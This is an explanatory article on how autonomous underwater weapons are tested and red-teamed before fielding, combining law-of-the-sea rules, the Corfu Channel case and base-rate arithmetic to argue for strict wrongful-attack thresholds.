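# Testing, red-teaming and performance thresholds before autonomous weapons are fielded

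## What an autonomous weapon is, and what testing before fielding means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It need not look like a robot or contain artificial intelligence. For example, the US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, released a torpedo at passing submarines. Newer designs have better sensors and often use recognition models trained on recorded data.

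A person still decides whether and where to switch on an autonomous weapon, but nobody reviews each attack before it happens. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Someone watching the screen of a remotely piloted drone might notice at the last moment that the target is a fishing boat. An autonomous weapon lacks that check, so tests before fielding have to catch such mistakes. In the United States, fielding officially means putting a weapon into operational use by any route, even as a prototype, so a navy that moors a single prototype to guard a real port has fielded it.

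### Who picks the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track the target, time the shot and steer itself in, so a homing missile fired at a ship the operator chose is semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the popular terms, which place the human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for other autonomous weapons.

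The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group. Under the directive, a particular flotilla of enemy vessels qualifies, but a general class, such as every submarine of a certain model, does not. An officer who orders a weapon to sink any submarine of that model has therefore left the selection of targets to the weapon. Diplomats have reached much the same view. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the reading offered to delegates is that a system still counts as autonomous if it is given only a category of targets and left to determine which objects fall within it.

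That session produced the first characterization of these weapons that a UN expert group has adopted by consensus. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by the human operating it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari objects that "operating together" is loose. In a network, one node may detect a target, a second may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can shift between nodes from one engagement to the next. Sari is concerned with legal scope, but the same looseness creates a problem for testers, because the combination that passed the tests may not be the one that attacks if nobody can say in advance which sensor will feed which weapon.

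International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not set a standard for testing. According to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post, the United States and Russia pressed in September for changes that removed from the draft a requirement that such systems work predictably and safely. A provision that a person verify targets identified by AI was also removed. In November the states party to the convention agreed on two more years of work and no binding rules. Each country still decides for itself how much testing is enough. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the American rules, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days, and the Pentagon was still revising them after the September talks.

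### Why deep water favours autonomy

Militaries want autonomy partly for places where an enemy jams communications or terrain blocks them. Under water, the main obstacle to communication is the water itself. *Underwater acoustic communications* (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025) gives a range of a few metres for radio at about 10 kHz and no more than about 100 metres for light, depending on how clear the water is. Sound can travel tens or even hundreds of kilometres, but it carries only a few kilobits per second over 10 km. Over several tens of kilometres, the typical rate falls to a few hundred bits per second, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*.

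Sound is also slow, at about 1,500 metres per second in water. If an operator is 10 km from a weapon, the weapon's report takes almost 7 seconds to arrive, and an order to stop takes just as long to get back. A torpedo running at 30 knots covers about 200 metres in those roughly 13 seconds. The delay is a drawback, but the order can still arrive in time if the target is a kilometre or two away.

The channel's low bandwidth does more harm than its delay. An order to stop fits into a few dozen bits, but the evidence an operator would need to decide whether to send it takes far more. One second of ordinary digital sound from a single underwater microphone (16,000 samples of 16 bits each) is 256,000 bits, which takes almost a minute and a half to send over a link of 3 kilobits per second. Compression shortens the wait but discards detail. The operator may therefore receive the weapon's classification,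 "hostile submarine, bearing 040", with very little of the data behind it, and approving an attack on that basis adds little to the weapon's own assessment.

The link may also fail altogether. Echoes from the surface and the seabed smear the signal, waves make it fade within seconds, and a drifting transmitter can enter a zone that sound barely reaches. Li and colleagues warn that network designs that ignore these features often fail catastrophically. A weapon classed as operator-supervised is supervised only while its link works, so its test report ought to state how often the link worked.

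None of this makes autonomy unavoidable, especially close to shore. A fixed weapon can have a cable, or a surface buoy can relay messages, using sound underwater and radio above. Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* describes a multinational exercise in which a seabed sensor detected an uncrewed underwater vehicle in a channel. An operator saw the track on a screen seconds later and could decide how to respond. The article also argues that harbours need responses "at machine speed", since attackers may send swarms of small, cheap vehicles. Near a base, then, the case for removing the operator rests on the number and speed of attackers and on the fear that an enemy will cut the cable. This case is weaker than the one for a weapon moored in deep water far from any friendly ship.

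### Underwater weapons of this kind

The clearest current example is the US Navy's Hammerhead mine, which replaces the retired CAPTOR. Military Aerospace's *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026) describes how it works. A mooring holds a sealed container at a set depth. Acoustic sensors detect and classify submarines, and onboard processing determines whether a contact is hostile. If it is, the container releases a Mark 54 lightweight torpedo, which homes in on the target by itself. A communications module can receive updates and transmit status, which is about as much as an acoustic link can carry. The Navy ordered $21.5 million of Hammerhead components in February 2026, with the work due to finish in January 2027. Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026) reports that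 the main contract covers design, testing and prototype units, and could exceed $275.6 million with all its options.

Hammerhead meets the ordinary definition of an autonomous weapon, but the Navy calls it a mine, and Directive 3000.09 excludes mines. This label may help explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

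In April 2025 Anduril, an American defence company, unveiled Copperhead-M, a torpedo built for launch from uncrewed vehicles. Customers choose how much the torpedo decides for itself. In DefenseScoop's *Anduril unveils new torpedo that can be launched by underwater drones*, an Anduril vice president says "the robot can make decisions" about which targets to address, within parameters set by the operator. The same hardware could therefore be semi-autonomous under some settings and autonomous under others, and testing it in semi-autonomous mode would reveal little about how it behaves in autonomous mode. Anduril also advertises that it can change how the torpedo seeks targets with a software update alone. This is useful against new threats, but it means the version in the water may differ from any version that was tested. In 2026 Army Recognition's *Anduril Copperhead 500M breaks speed records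 with high agility maneuvers* reported water trials of the larger armed model.

Other systems are not armed but could be. The US Navy is planning a weapon payload named Hunter for Orca, its large uncrewed submarine, though it is unclear whether the payload will involve torpedoes, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Pairs Heavyweight Torpedo with USV in a New Program Effort*.

### The kinds of test

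Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" developmental and operational testing. It defines none of these terms, so the definitions below follow their usual engineering sense.

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification. The work is exacting, but each question has a definite answer. If the specification requires two sensors to agree before the weapon releases a torpedo, engineers can read the code, feed the system conflicting signals on a bench and confirm that it does not release one.

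Validation checks that the specification fits the real task. Suppose the specification requires the weapon to attack any submerged object heading for the base at more than 5 knots. A weapon that followed this rule flawlessly would pass verification, but it could fail validation by sinking a research submersible coming in for repairs. Validation is harder than verification for a weapon that picks its own targets, because somebody has to define "attacker" in terms that a sensor can measure.

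Engineers do developmental testing while the design can still change. They use simulations, water tanks and instrumented ranges, and vary one condition at a time. They expect failures, since each one shows them something to fix. Results from this stage tend to overstate how well the weapon will perform in use, because the testers know the equipment intimately and have often tuned it under the same conditions in which they measure it.

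In operational testing, ordinary users operate the weapon under realistic conditions before it is fielded. A regular crew lays it, in bad weather if necessary, with the same training and manuals that other crews will get. Under the directive, the conditions should include adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The directive also requires further testing when the system later changes, to check that its safety features have not degraded. For a torpedo that receives software updates, this would be the most important provision.

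Red-teaming is a deliberate search for conditions that make the system fail, by people rewarded for finding them. A red team might tow a noise-maker behind a trawler, or look for the one angle from which a ferry sounds like a submarine. Because these conditions are not a representative sample of what the system would meet at sea, the results give no error rate. A team that finds ten failures in a week has proved that they can happen, but has not measured how often ordinary traffic would cause them. Directive 3000.09 does not use the term. The White House memorandum uses it, but for joint exercises with companies to protect American AI from theft and misuse.

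The same memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Operational tests mostly measure reliability, while red teams probe robustness. For a weapon that must act alone, poor robustness is the greater risk.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

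The directive says that all this testing should give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, but it doesn't specify a number. People in this field use "confidence" to mean three different things, which causes considerable confusion when a figure for one is mistaken for a figure for another.

A confidence score is the number that a recognition model attaches to its own answer. For example, when a weapon detects a contact by sound, its model might return "submarine, 0.97". The score may be far from the actual probability that the contact is a submarine. A common type of model divides a total of 1 among the classes in its training data. It does this even when the contact belongs to none of those classes, and one class may still get nearly all of the total.

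Testers use a confidence level to describe how strongly a set of results supports a claim about an error rate. Suppose they report, at 95% confidence, that the weapon misclassifies fewer than 1 harmless ship in 1,000. They mean that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most 5% of such test campaigns would produce results as good as theirs. The claim is about the error rate over many trials, so it doesn't give the probability that the weapon is misclassifying the contact now in front of its sensor. It also applies only to conditions like those of the trials.

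The third meaning is a commander's justified trust, a well-founded belief that the weapon will behave acceptably on a particular mission. The grounds for that belief include test statistics, where the tests took place, whether the waters there resemble those of the mission, what the red team found and whether anyone has changed the software since. A commander can have a 95% confidence level and still be right to withhold trust, for instance if every trial took place in summer and the mission is in winter. Below, "confidence score" and "confidence level" keep their technical senses, and "trust" refers to the commander's state of mind.

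### A constructed example: the weapon at the harbour approach

The following case, including its port and weapon, is invented, and it uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

A state moors an underwater weapon in its territorial sea, in the approach to a naval base. The weapon works much as Hammerhead does, except that it guards against surface vessels as well as submarines. Once the base has switched it on, it listens for vessels and attacks any it classifies as attackers, without human approval. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through these waters, so they may cross them as long as they do not harm the state's peace, good order or security. Most of the vessels the weapon detects therefore have a right to be there. Any use of force against a vessel that is not attacking is a wrongful attack.

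Fifty thousand ships pass each year, and each passage counts as one contact. We assume that 1 in 100,000 contacts is a real attacker. This share is the base rate, and a war could push it far higher.

With these figures, about 137 ships pass each day, and an attacker comes once every two years on average. If attackers arrive independently of one another, about six years in ten will have none. In such a year, all 50,000 ships that pass are ones the weapon should not attack.

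## Defining attack and passage so that a test can tell them apart

Before the harbour weapon is tested, somebody must decide for every vessel in the trial whether attacking it would be right. The weapon passes if its choices match those decisions, which come from law and policy. If the decisions are wrong, engineers can run the trial flawlessly and still learn nothing useful, so the work starts with establishing what foreign ships may do in these waters and what the coastal state may do about those that break the rules.

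### Which passage is innocent

*Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone*, Part II of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, gives ships of all states the right of innocent passage through the territorial sea (Article 17), which can extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. Under Article 18, passage means crossing that sea or travelling to or from a port, and it must be continuous and expeditious. A ship may still stop and anchor as part of ordinary navigation, because it is in distress, or to help others in danger. A freighter drifting without power in front of the naval base is therefore still in passage, even though it does not look like ordinary traffic.

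Article 19 lists twelve kinds of activity that stop passage from being innocent. The first is the threat or use of force against the state. The list also includes spying, weapons practice, fishing, survey work, serious deliberate pollution and any other activity without a direct bearing on passage. A trawler that lowers its nets is therefore no longer in innocent passage, even though it poses no danger to the base.

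Article 20 requires submarines and other underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag. A submarine that stays submerged breaks this rule, whether its crew is spying or merely avoiding bad weather. In peacetime, a submerged foreign submarine is only a rule-breaker, though a designer may be tempted to define it as an enemy because a sensor can measure depth.

### What the coastal state may do about a breach

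Article 25 lets the coastal state take "the necessary steps" to prevent passage that is not innocent, without listing them. Under Article 30, if a foreign warship breaks the state's rules on passage and disregards a request to comply, the state may require it to leave the territorial sea immediately. The warship otherwise keeps its immunity, so the state may not board it or arrest its crew. Sinking it for the same offence would go far beyond what these articles allow. A state may use force in self-defence, but fishing, surveying or travelling submerged is not an attack.

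The necessary steps can go beyond words. In the 1980s, Sweden dropped depth charges while hunting submarines it believed were foreign, and lawyers disagree about how much force a state may use against a submarine that refuses to surface or leave. But officers ordered those charges and could have held back. The harbour weapon has no radio to hail a ship, and the only step it can take by itself is to fire. The base or a patrol boat has to make the request and the demand to leave, and the weapon's role is to report the sounds it has detected.

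A state may also temporarily suspend innocent passage in a specified area, after publishing the suspension, if this is essential to its security. Suspension would reduce traffic near the weapon, but a captain who missed the notice and entered the area would not be an attacker for that reason.

Conduct that is unlawful but falls short of attack is likely to become more common. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) expects cheap, stealthy uncrewed craft to suit the "grey zone" between peace and armed conflict, and warns that a state that misjudges its opponent's response there may start a fight nobody planned. In an interview with the SPIL Blog, the naval lawyer Raul Pedrozo acknowledges that grey-zone acts fall below the threshold for military action in self-defence, but argues that continued acceptance of the concept weakens deterrence and encourages aggressive states. His objection has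 some force here, because an adversary who knows that the weapon ignores trespassers can trespass without fearing it. But even if the weapon may not fire at trespassers, the navy can still send a frigate.

### Straits have different rules

The United Nations' *Straits Used for International Navigation*, Part III of the same Convention, gives ships a stronger right, transit passage, in most straits that connect one part of the high seas or an exclusive economic zone with another. Bordering states may not hamper or suspend it (Articles 38 and 44). Under Article 39, ships must proceed without delay, refrain from any threat or use of force, and do only what belongs to their "normal modes" of transit, unless an emergency requires otherwise. On the usual reading, a submarine's normal mode is submerged. A foreign submarine at a depth of 60 metres would therefore be breaking the law in the harbour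 approach but exercising a right in a nearby strait, even though it would sound the same in both places.

Other behaviour that looks military can also be normal. The *Newport Manual*, a restatement of the law of naval warfare from the US Naval War College, covers a similar right of passage through archipelagos. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), written by one of the manual's authors, the normal mode of such passage may include sailing in a protective formation, launching aircraft and carrying out acoustic surveillance. A weapon that treated formations or sonar pulses as proof of attack would misjudge such passage. The weapon's operating envelope, the conditions for which it has been tested and approved, must therefore specify the waters, and moving the weapon into a strait requires a new answer key.

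### The Corfu Channel case

The leading case on weapons and innocent passage concerns mines. In May 1946 an Albanian shore battery fired at two British cruisers in the Corfu Channel, a strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. In October Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to find out whether Albania would fire again. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Albanian coast, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 45 people and wounded 42, according to *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the channel, but nobody proved who had laid them.

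The International Court of Justice (1949) held Albania responsible all the same. Albania watched this coast so closely that it must have known about the minelaying, so it had a duty to announce the minefield and warn the ships. Its lookouts reported the squadron at about 13:00, but Albania did nothing to warn the ships before the first mine exploded shortly before 15:00. The Court based the duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which it called even more exacting in peace than in war. In our example the state moored the weapon itself, so it knows the weapon is there. It has to publish a danger area, although it can presumably keep the exact mooring position secret.

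Albania also argued that the passage had not been innocent. Its coastguards had reported warships manoeuvring in combat formation with soldiers on board. Although the coastguards had an excellent view of the channel, the Court found that they were mistaken. The ships had sailed one behind another and had manoeuvred only after the first explosion, to save lives. The soldiers were probably the cruisers' usual marines. The guns were unloaded and in their normal positions. The crews were at action stations, and the Court accepted that Britain meant to show enough force to discourage another shelling, but it still held, by 14 votes to 2, that the passage did not violate Albania's sovereignty.

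The Court drew on Admiralty telegrams, officers' testimony and the history of the shelling in May to reach that view. An underwater microphone would have detected only four warships close to a hostile shore.

In November the British navy returned to clear the mines, against Albania's express wishes and with an aircraft carrier in the covering force. The Court held unanimously that this operation did violate Albania's sovereignty. It also found that the operation was not a demonstration of force meant to exert political pressure, and it considered declaring the violation to be sufficient redress. So a large foreign fleet can be in a state's waters unlawfully without attacking it.

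The case does not fully settle the question of the harbour approach, because it concerned a strait and the Court expressly left open whether warships have the same right in other territorial waters. The Convention grants innocent passage to "ships" and makes no exception for warships, but States still interpret that right differently.

### The 1907 rules on unattended weapons

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is the main precedent for regulating a naval weapon that nobody is watching, although the Court did not rely on it, because it applies in wartime. *Legal Characterization of LAMS*, an article on lethal autonomous maritime systems, traces the convention to the unrestricted use of contact mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The text, which the U.S. State Department reproduces, bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Moored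 mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they miss. States that lay moored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and, when they stop watching the mines, announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. Neutral states must give advance notice.

The treaty binds only if every state in the war is a party, and a history of it, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It covers only mines that explode on contact, which leaves out modern types. The same history concludes that the treaty has still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

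These rules are much easier to test against than the rules on passage. An engineer can cut a mooring cable in a tank and check whether the weapon disarms itself. *From technology to law*, an article on the legal status of sea drones, proposes extending the one-hour limit to autonomous craft that lose contact with their headquarters. The harbour weapon could meet such a limit even over a poor acoustic link, because a message renewing its permission to operate can be as short as an order to stop. But the Hague rules restrict when and where a weapon is live, and do not help it choose between two ships that pass during that time.

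### Hostile act and hostile intent

Armed forces turn the law into orders through rules of engagement, which set out when they may use force. The standing American rules permit self-defence in response to either a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the country, its forces or other people and property under their protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not have to mean immediate.

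A hostile act is an event, such as a torpedo launch, so testers can stage one and see whether the weapon detects it. To judge hostile intent, a commander must forecast what somebody is about to do, using everything available, including intelligence, the political situation, ignored warnings and the way the other ship is moving. To test a weapon for the same ability, somebody must first reduce intent to a list of signs that sensors can detect. The test will then measure how well the weapon detects those signs, but not whether they reveal intent.

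*Some current and enduring challenges in the application and interpretation* explains that in armed conflict, the law of naval warfare is concerned with the status of the ship or aircraft, whereas a commander on land is concerned with the status or conduct of people. An enemy warship is a lawful target even if it is sailing peacefully home. "Hostile" then describes what a vessel is, which a recognition model has a better chance of judging from sound.

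Telling lawful targets from other ships is still difficult, because a merchant ship's legal status can depend on its cargo, its destination or a government's announcement. A tanker that is a lawful target may sound exactly like one that is not. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* recounts that during the Falklands War, Britain declared that craft supporting what it called the "illegal occupation" would be regarded as hostile and liable to attack. The institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* reports that Ukrainian sea drones badly damaged two such tankers in late 2025. The *Newport Manual* holds that declaring an exclusion zone does not release a state from its duty to spare civilian and neutral vessels that are not military objectives.

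The harbour weapon guards a base in peacetime, so its specification concerns what vessels do. It would need a different specification and different tests in wartime. According to the *Newport Manual*, any use of armed force by one state against another, however small, creates an international armed conflict, so the weapon itself might start the war.

### Uncrewed vehicles

Lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed craft can be a warship. Article 29 defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that bears its marks, is commanded by a commissioned officer and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. The US Navy's handbook allows the officer and crew to work remotely, and the *Newport Manual* agrees, though it classes expendable, explosive-laden craft as weapons. *From technology to law* argues instead that Article 29 requires a crew on board, so an uncrewed craft able to deliver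 force is better understood as a weapon, like a mine or torpedo. Ukraine does not appear to have registered its sea drones as ships.

Classifying an uncrewed vehicle as a warship rather than a weapon has large legal consequences. A warship has immunity and, on most readings, a right of innocent passage, and an attack on it may entitle its state to self-defence. A weapon has no right of passage, but a vehicle without that right is not necessarily attacking. An uncrewed vehicle under the harbour approach might be mapping the seabed for a cable company or carrying explosives, and the same hull and motor could be used for either. The specification should therefore give an uncrewed vehicle the same protection as any other vehicle until there is evidence of an attack, however the legal question is resolved.

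### Whether sonar and movement can reveal intent

Suppose testers hire a motor yacht and give its skipper one of two sealed orders. One tells him to cross the approach on his way to a marina. The other tells him to begin a bombing run along the same track. Until the tracks diverge, the weapon's sensors receive the same data in both trials, so no model, however well trained, can tell the two intentions apart. At best, it can rely on the base rate of 1 in 100,000.

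Even a suspicious track is usually harmless when attackers are so rare. Suppose half of all attackers leave the shipping lane and run at the base at high speed, and only 1 harmless vessel in 1,000 does the same. With 50,000 passages a year, about 50 harmless vessels a year will make such a run. An attacker comes once every two years on average, so a hostile run happens about once every four years. The weapon would therefore detect about 200 harmless runs for each hostile one. Many of the harmless vessels might be pilot boats or lifeboats, and a lifeboat on its way to a burning ship will not slow down for a warning.

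The Corfu coastguards got the ships' formation wrong, before any question of intent arose. A weapon might have measured the formation more accurately, but it would still have lacked the telegrams that bore on intent.

Sonar provides better evidence of acts than of intent. A torpedo is noisy when it is launched and when it runs at full speed, although later testing must establish how reliably a model can recognise these sounds. The safest specification therefore requires evidence that an attack has begun, and does not let the weapon infer intent from movement. Under this rule, the attacker will sometimes get the first shot, and a boat packed with explosives may give no acoustic warning before it strikes. The state could loosen the rule, but that would put some lifeboats at risk, so the specification below leaves fast boats to guards and barriers.

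### A specification with four labels

| Label | What it covers | Evidence the weapon could have | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking | A vessel using force against the base or ships near it | A torpedo launch traced to the vessel, with the torpedo running towards the base or a ship | Attack, if no other vessel is likely to be hit |
| Unlawful but not attacking | A submerged foreign submarine, a trawler with its nets down, a survey ship at work, a warship that refuses to leave | Depth, winch noise, repeated survey pulses, long loitering | Report to the base, which can hail the vessel, demand that it leave or send a patrol boat; no attack |
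| In passage | A ship crossing or heading to or from port, including one that has stopped in distress | A steady track on the surface, familiar engine noise, a matching radio identity relayed by the base | Record the contact and leave it alone |
| Unknown | Any contact for which the evidence is weak, contradictory or unfamiliar | Too little to support another label | Abstain from attack, report and keep listening |

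Every vessel in a trial is in one of the three states described by the first three labels, but the weapon can also label a vessel "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, so there are twelve possible outcomes. A wrongful attack happens in only two of them, when the weapon labels a vessel "attacking" that is in passage or merely breaking the rules. Confusing those two kinds of vessel with each other leads to little more than an unnecessary radio call. A single accuracy figure would mix all these mistakes, so the test report should give the twelve counts separately.

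The specification also settles some difficult cases in advance. A foreign frigate that fires a practice torpedo out to sea has broken Article 19, but the weapon may only report it. A stopped ship might be in distress or might have stopped for a harmful purpose. If the weapon cannot distinguish the two, it should classify the ship as "unknown", and the base can ask the captain.

### How a two-label weapon passes every test

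Now suppose the navy had written a simpler specification, which required the weapon to classify each contact as hostile or friendly and attack the hostile ones. Testers assemble 500 contacts. They label 400 merchant ships friendly and 60 simulated attackers hostile. They also label as hostile 40 foreign submarines crossing the area submerged, because such submarines have no legitimate reason to be there. The weapon's classifications match all 500 labels.

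It has also attacked 40 vessels that were not attacking anyone, so 40 of its 100 attacks were wrongful even though its score is 100%. The test cannot reveal this, because the answer key contains the same error as the specification. A larger trial would make matters worse in one respect, because it would give the navy more statistical confidence in a score that counts wrongful attacks as correct.

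The two labels are a problem even when no submarine is involved. A ship does not have to be friendly to have a right of innocent passage. The British squadron in the Corfu Channel was not friendly to Albania, but it had a right to be there. A ship from a rival state fits neither label, so whoever prepares the test data has to choose one, perhaps without asking a lawyer. And because the scheme has no "unknown" class, the weapon must assign an unfamiliar contact, such as a dredger whose sound is new to it, to one of the two.

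RMIT University's *Australia's Trade and the Threat of Autonomous Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles* recommends designing uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) so that investigators can establish whether a "killer UUV" followed its programming and whether that programming matched the state's obligations under international law. The two-label weapon would do well on the first point but fail on the second. Investigators would normally check these points after an incident, but a navy can cheaply check the second beforehand. It can describe each test contact in plain words to maritime lawyers and experienced ship's captains who have not seen the specification, and ask which ones the weapon may attack. If they would spare a vessel that the answer key marks as hostile, the navy should correct the key and the specification before any weapon goes in the water.

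## How rare a wrongful attack must be

The four-label specification defines which attacks are wrongful, but not how many the navy can accept. Only a weapon that never fires can guarantee no wrongful attacks, and no test can show that an error rate is exactly zero. The performance threshold, here the highest rate of wrongful attacks at which the navy may field the weapon, therefore has to be a number above zero that somebody is prepared to justify.

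### From years to passages

The limit on wrongful attacks should be based on the harm one could do. A torpedo might kill twenty people on a freighter or hundreds on a ferry, and hitting a foreign warship might start a war. Suppose the government weighs this and decides it could tolerate at most one wrongful attack in 20 years. About 50,000 ships pass each year, or 1,000,000 in 20 years, so the limit is one wrongful attack per million passages.

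The choice of 20 years is a political judgement, and the rest of the calculation is arithmetic. The limit is an average, so a wrongful attack could still happen sooner. If errors occur independently at exactly this rate, the chance of at least one is about 5% in any year and about 63% over 20 years. A government that wanted a 95% chance of no wrongful attack in 20 years would need a rate of about one in 20 million. If the navy guarded ten such approaches with weapons that just met the one-in-a-million limit, it should expect a wrongful attack every two years on average.

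An average can also hide a danger to one kind of ship. Suppose dredgers make 100 of the 50,000 passages, and the weapon attacks a dredger on one passage in 1,000. That produces a wrongful attack every ten years, twice the limit, even if the weapon never harms any other ship. Each class of vessel, or at least each unusual one, therefore needs its own limit as well.

Finally, the limit applies to the whole weapon. Even if the recognition model correctly identifies an attacker, the torpedo may home in on the ferry behind it. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that the weapon attacks every contact it classifies as an attacker and that nothing else goes wrong. The false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless contacts that the weapon classifies as attackers, then equals the rate of wrongful attacks.

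### Fifty false alarms for every half an attacker

Suppose tests show that the weapon detects 99% of attackers and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent results in most fields. The harbour approach has 50,000 harmless passages a year, so the weapon would raise 50 false alarms a year. A real attacker comes once every two years on average, so the weapon would detect an average of 0.495 attackers a year. The share of alarms that are true would be 0.495 / (0.495 + 50), or about 1%. The weapon would attack a harmless ship almost every week, a thousand times more often than the limit allows.

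A system with 99% detection raises an alarm for 99% of attackers. A commander needs to know how likely an alarm is to be right, which people often assume is also 99%. That likelihood depends on the base rate of attackers, which is only 1 in 100,000 here.

The same model would be quite useful for warning the base, because a patrol boat could easily check one contact a week. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) make the similar point that whether to tolerate a 5% error rate depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only offers recommendations. In the harbour approach, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 2,500 wrongful attacks a year.

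### When an attack is worth the risk

Decision theory gives a rule for a single contact. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is a real attacker, C_w the cost of a wrongful attack and C_m the cost of a missed one. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_w, because it does harm only if the contact is innocent. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C_m. Attacking is the better choice only if its expected cost is lower, which happens when

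*p* > C_w / (C_w + C_m).

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as missing a legitimate target, the weapon should attack only if *p*, the probability that the target is legitimate, exceeds 99%. The recognition model's confidence score can't be used as *p*, because *p* has to account for the base rate of legitimate targets as well as the sounds.

Before the weapon detects any sound, the odds that a contact is an attacker are 1 to 99,999. For the probability to reach 99%, the odds must rise to 99 to 1, which is an increase by a factor of 99 × 99,999, or about 9.9 million. The weapon must therefore detect a sound that an attacker is about 9.9 million times more likely to make than a harmless ship is. An attacker is only 0.99 / 0.001 = 990 times more likely than a harmless ship to trigger an alarm from the model above, so the alarm falls short by a factor of 10,000.

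Multiplying these factors combines the evidence from several sensors, provided the sensors err independently. Two alarms of this quality would give a factor of 980,100, which is still too low, and three would be more than enough. But a damaged propeller that causes a false alarm at one microphone will probably cause one at the neighbouring microphone too, which is a reason for the specification to require different kinds of evidence, such as the sound of a launch and the track of a torpedo running towards the base.

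If 1 contact in 100 were an attacker in wartime, evidence with a factor of 9,801 would be enough to make it 99% likely that a contact was an attacker. In peacetime, the same evidence would make it only 9% likely. If a navy forgot to change the setting after a ceasefire, the weapon would be very dangerous even without a malfunction. The operating envelope should therefore include a range of base rates.

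The rule also implies that the one-in-a-million limit is too loose if a wrongful attack is as bad as 99 missed ones. About ten attackers will come in 20 years, and the weapon will make one wrongful attack in that time. Even if it stops all ten attackers, the state would be better off without it. For the weapon to break even, wrongful attacks could happen no more than once in about 198 years, or roughly once in ten million passages. So a government that accepts one wrongful attack in 20 years must believe that it is less than ten times as bad as a missed one, or else it has set its limit too loosely.

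The costs are hard to estimate, and C_m is easy to exaggerate. It covers only the harm that firing would have prevented and the other defences would not. A weapon that holds fire can still alert the base, and guards or barriers may stop the attack. If these other defences can be expected to prevent half the harm, C_m halves and the required probability rises from 99% to about 99.5%.

### What fewer false alarms cost

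Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the score a contact needs before the weapon treats it as an attacker, but some real attackers will then fall below that score. The table shows how this might work for the harbour weapon, starting from 99% detection and a 0.1% false alarm rate. It assumes that the scores of attackers and of harmless ships follow bell curves of equal width.

| False alarm rate | Wrongful attacks | Attackers detected | Missed attacks | Alarms that are true |
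|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 a year | 99% | One in 200 years | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 a year | 96% | One in 45 years | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | One in 2 years | 88% | One in 16 years | 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | One in 20 years | 75% | One in 8 years | 88% |
| 1 in 10 million | One in 200 years | 59% | One in 5 years | 98% |

To meet the one-in-a-million limit, the weapon has to let a quarter of attackers through. If the navy applied the 99% rule to each contact, the false alarm rate would drop to about one in 150 million, but six in ten attackers would get through. Some defence planners would question whether to buy such a weapon. It might still be worth having as one layer of defence among several, but the table shows that a safe setting can remove much of the military benefit.

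These figures come from the extreme tails of the curves, where testers will have little or no data, so the real figures may be much worse. Better sensors would improve every figure in the table, while an attacker imitating a harmless ship would worsen them.

### What published risk scales offer

The US military's general standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, rates a hazard by combining its severity with its probability. An accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. A presentation from NDIA, the American defence industry association, reproduces the standard's risk matrix. It rates a catastrophic accident as a "High" risk if it is frequent, probable or occasional, "Serious" if it is remote, and "Medium" if it is improbable.

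The words need numbers before anyone can compare them with a test result. Another NDIA presentation gives example figures from an earlier version, 882C, in which "improbable" meant a probability below one in a million, "remote" meant between one in a million and one in 1,000, and "frequent" meant more than one in ten. The standard describes probability over the life of an item. If the harbour weapon exactly met its limit of one wrongful attack per million passages, the probability per passage would be on the border between "remote" and "improbable". But the probability of at least one wrongful attack would be about 5% per year, which is "probable", and 63% over a service life of 20 years, which is "frequent". The weapon would therefore be a High risk under the standard.

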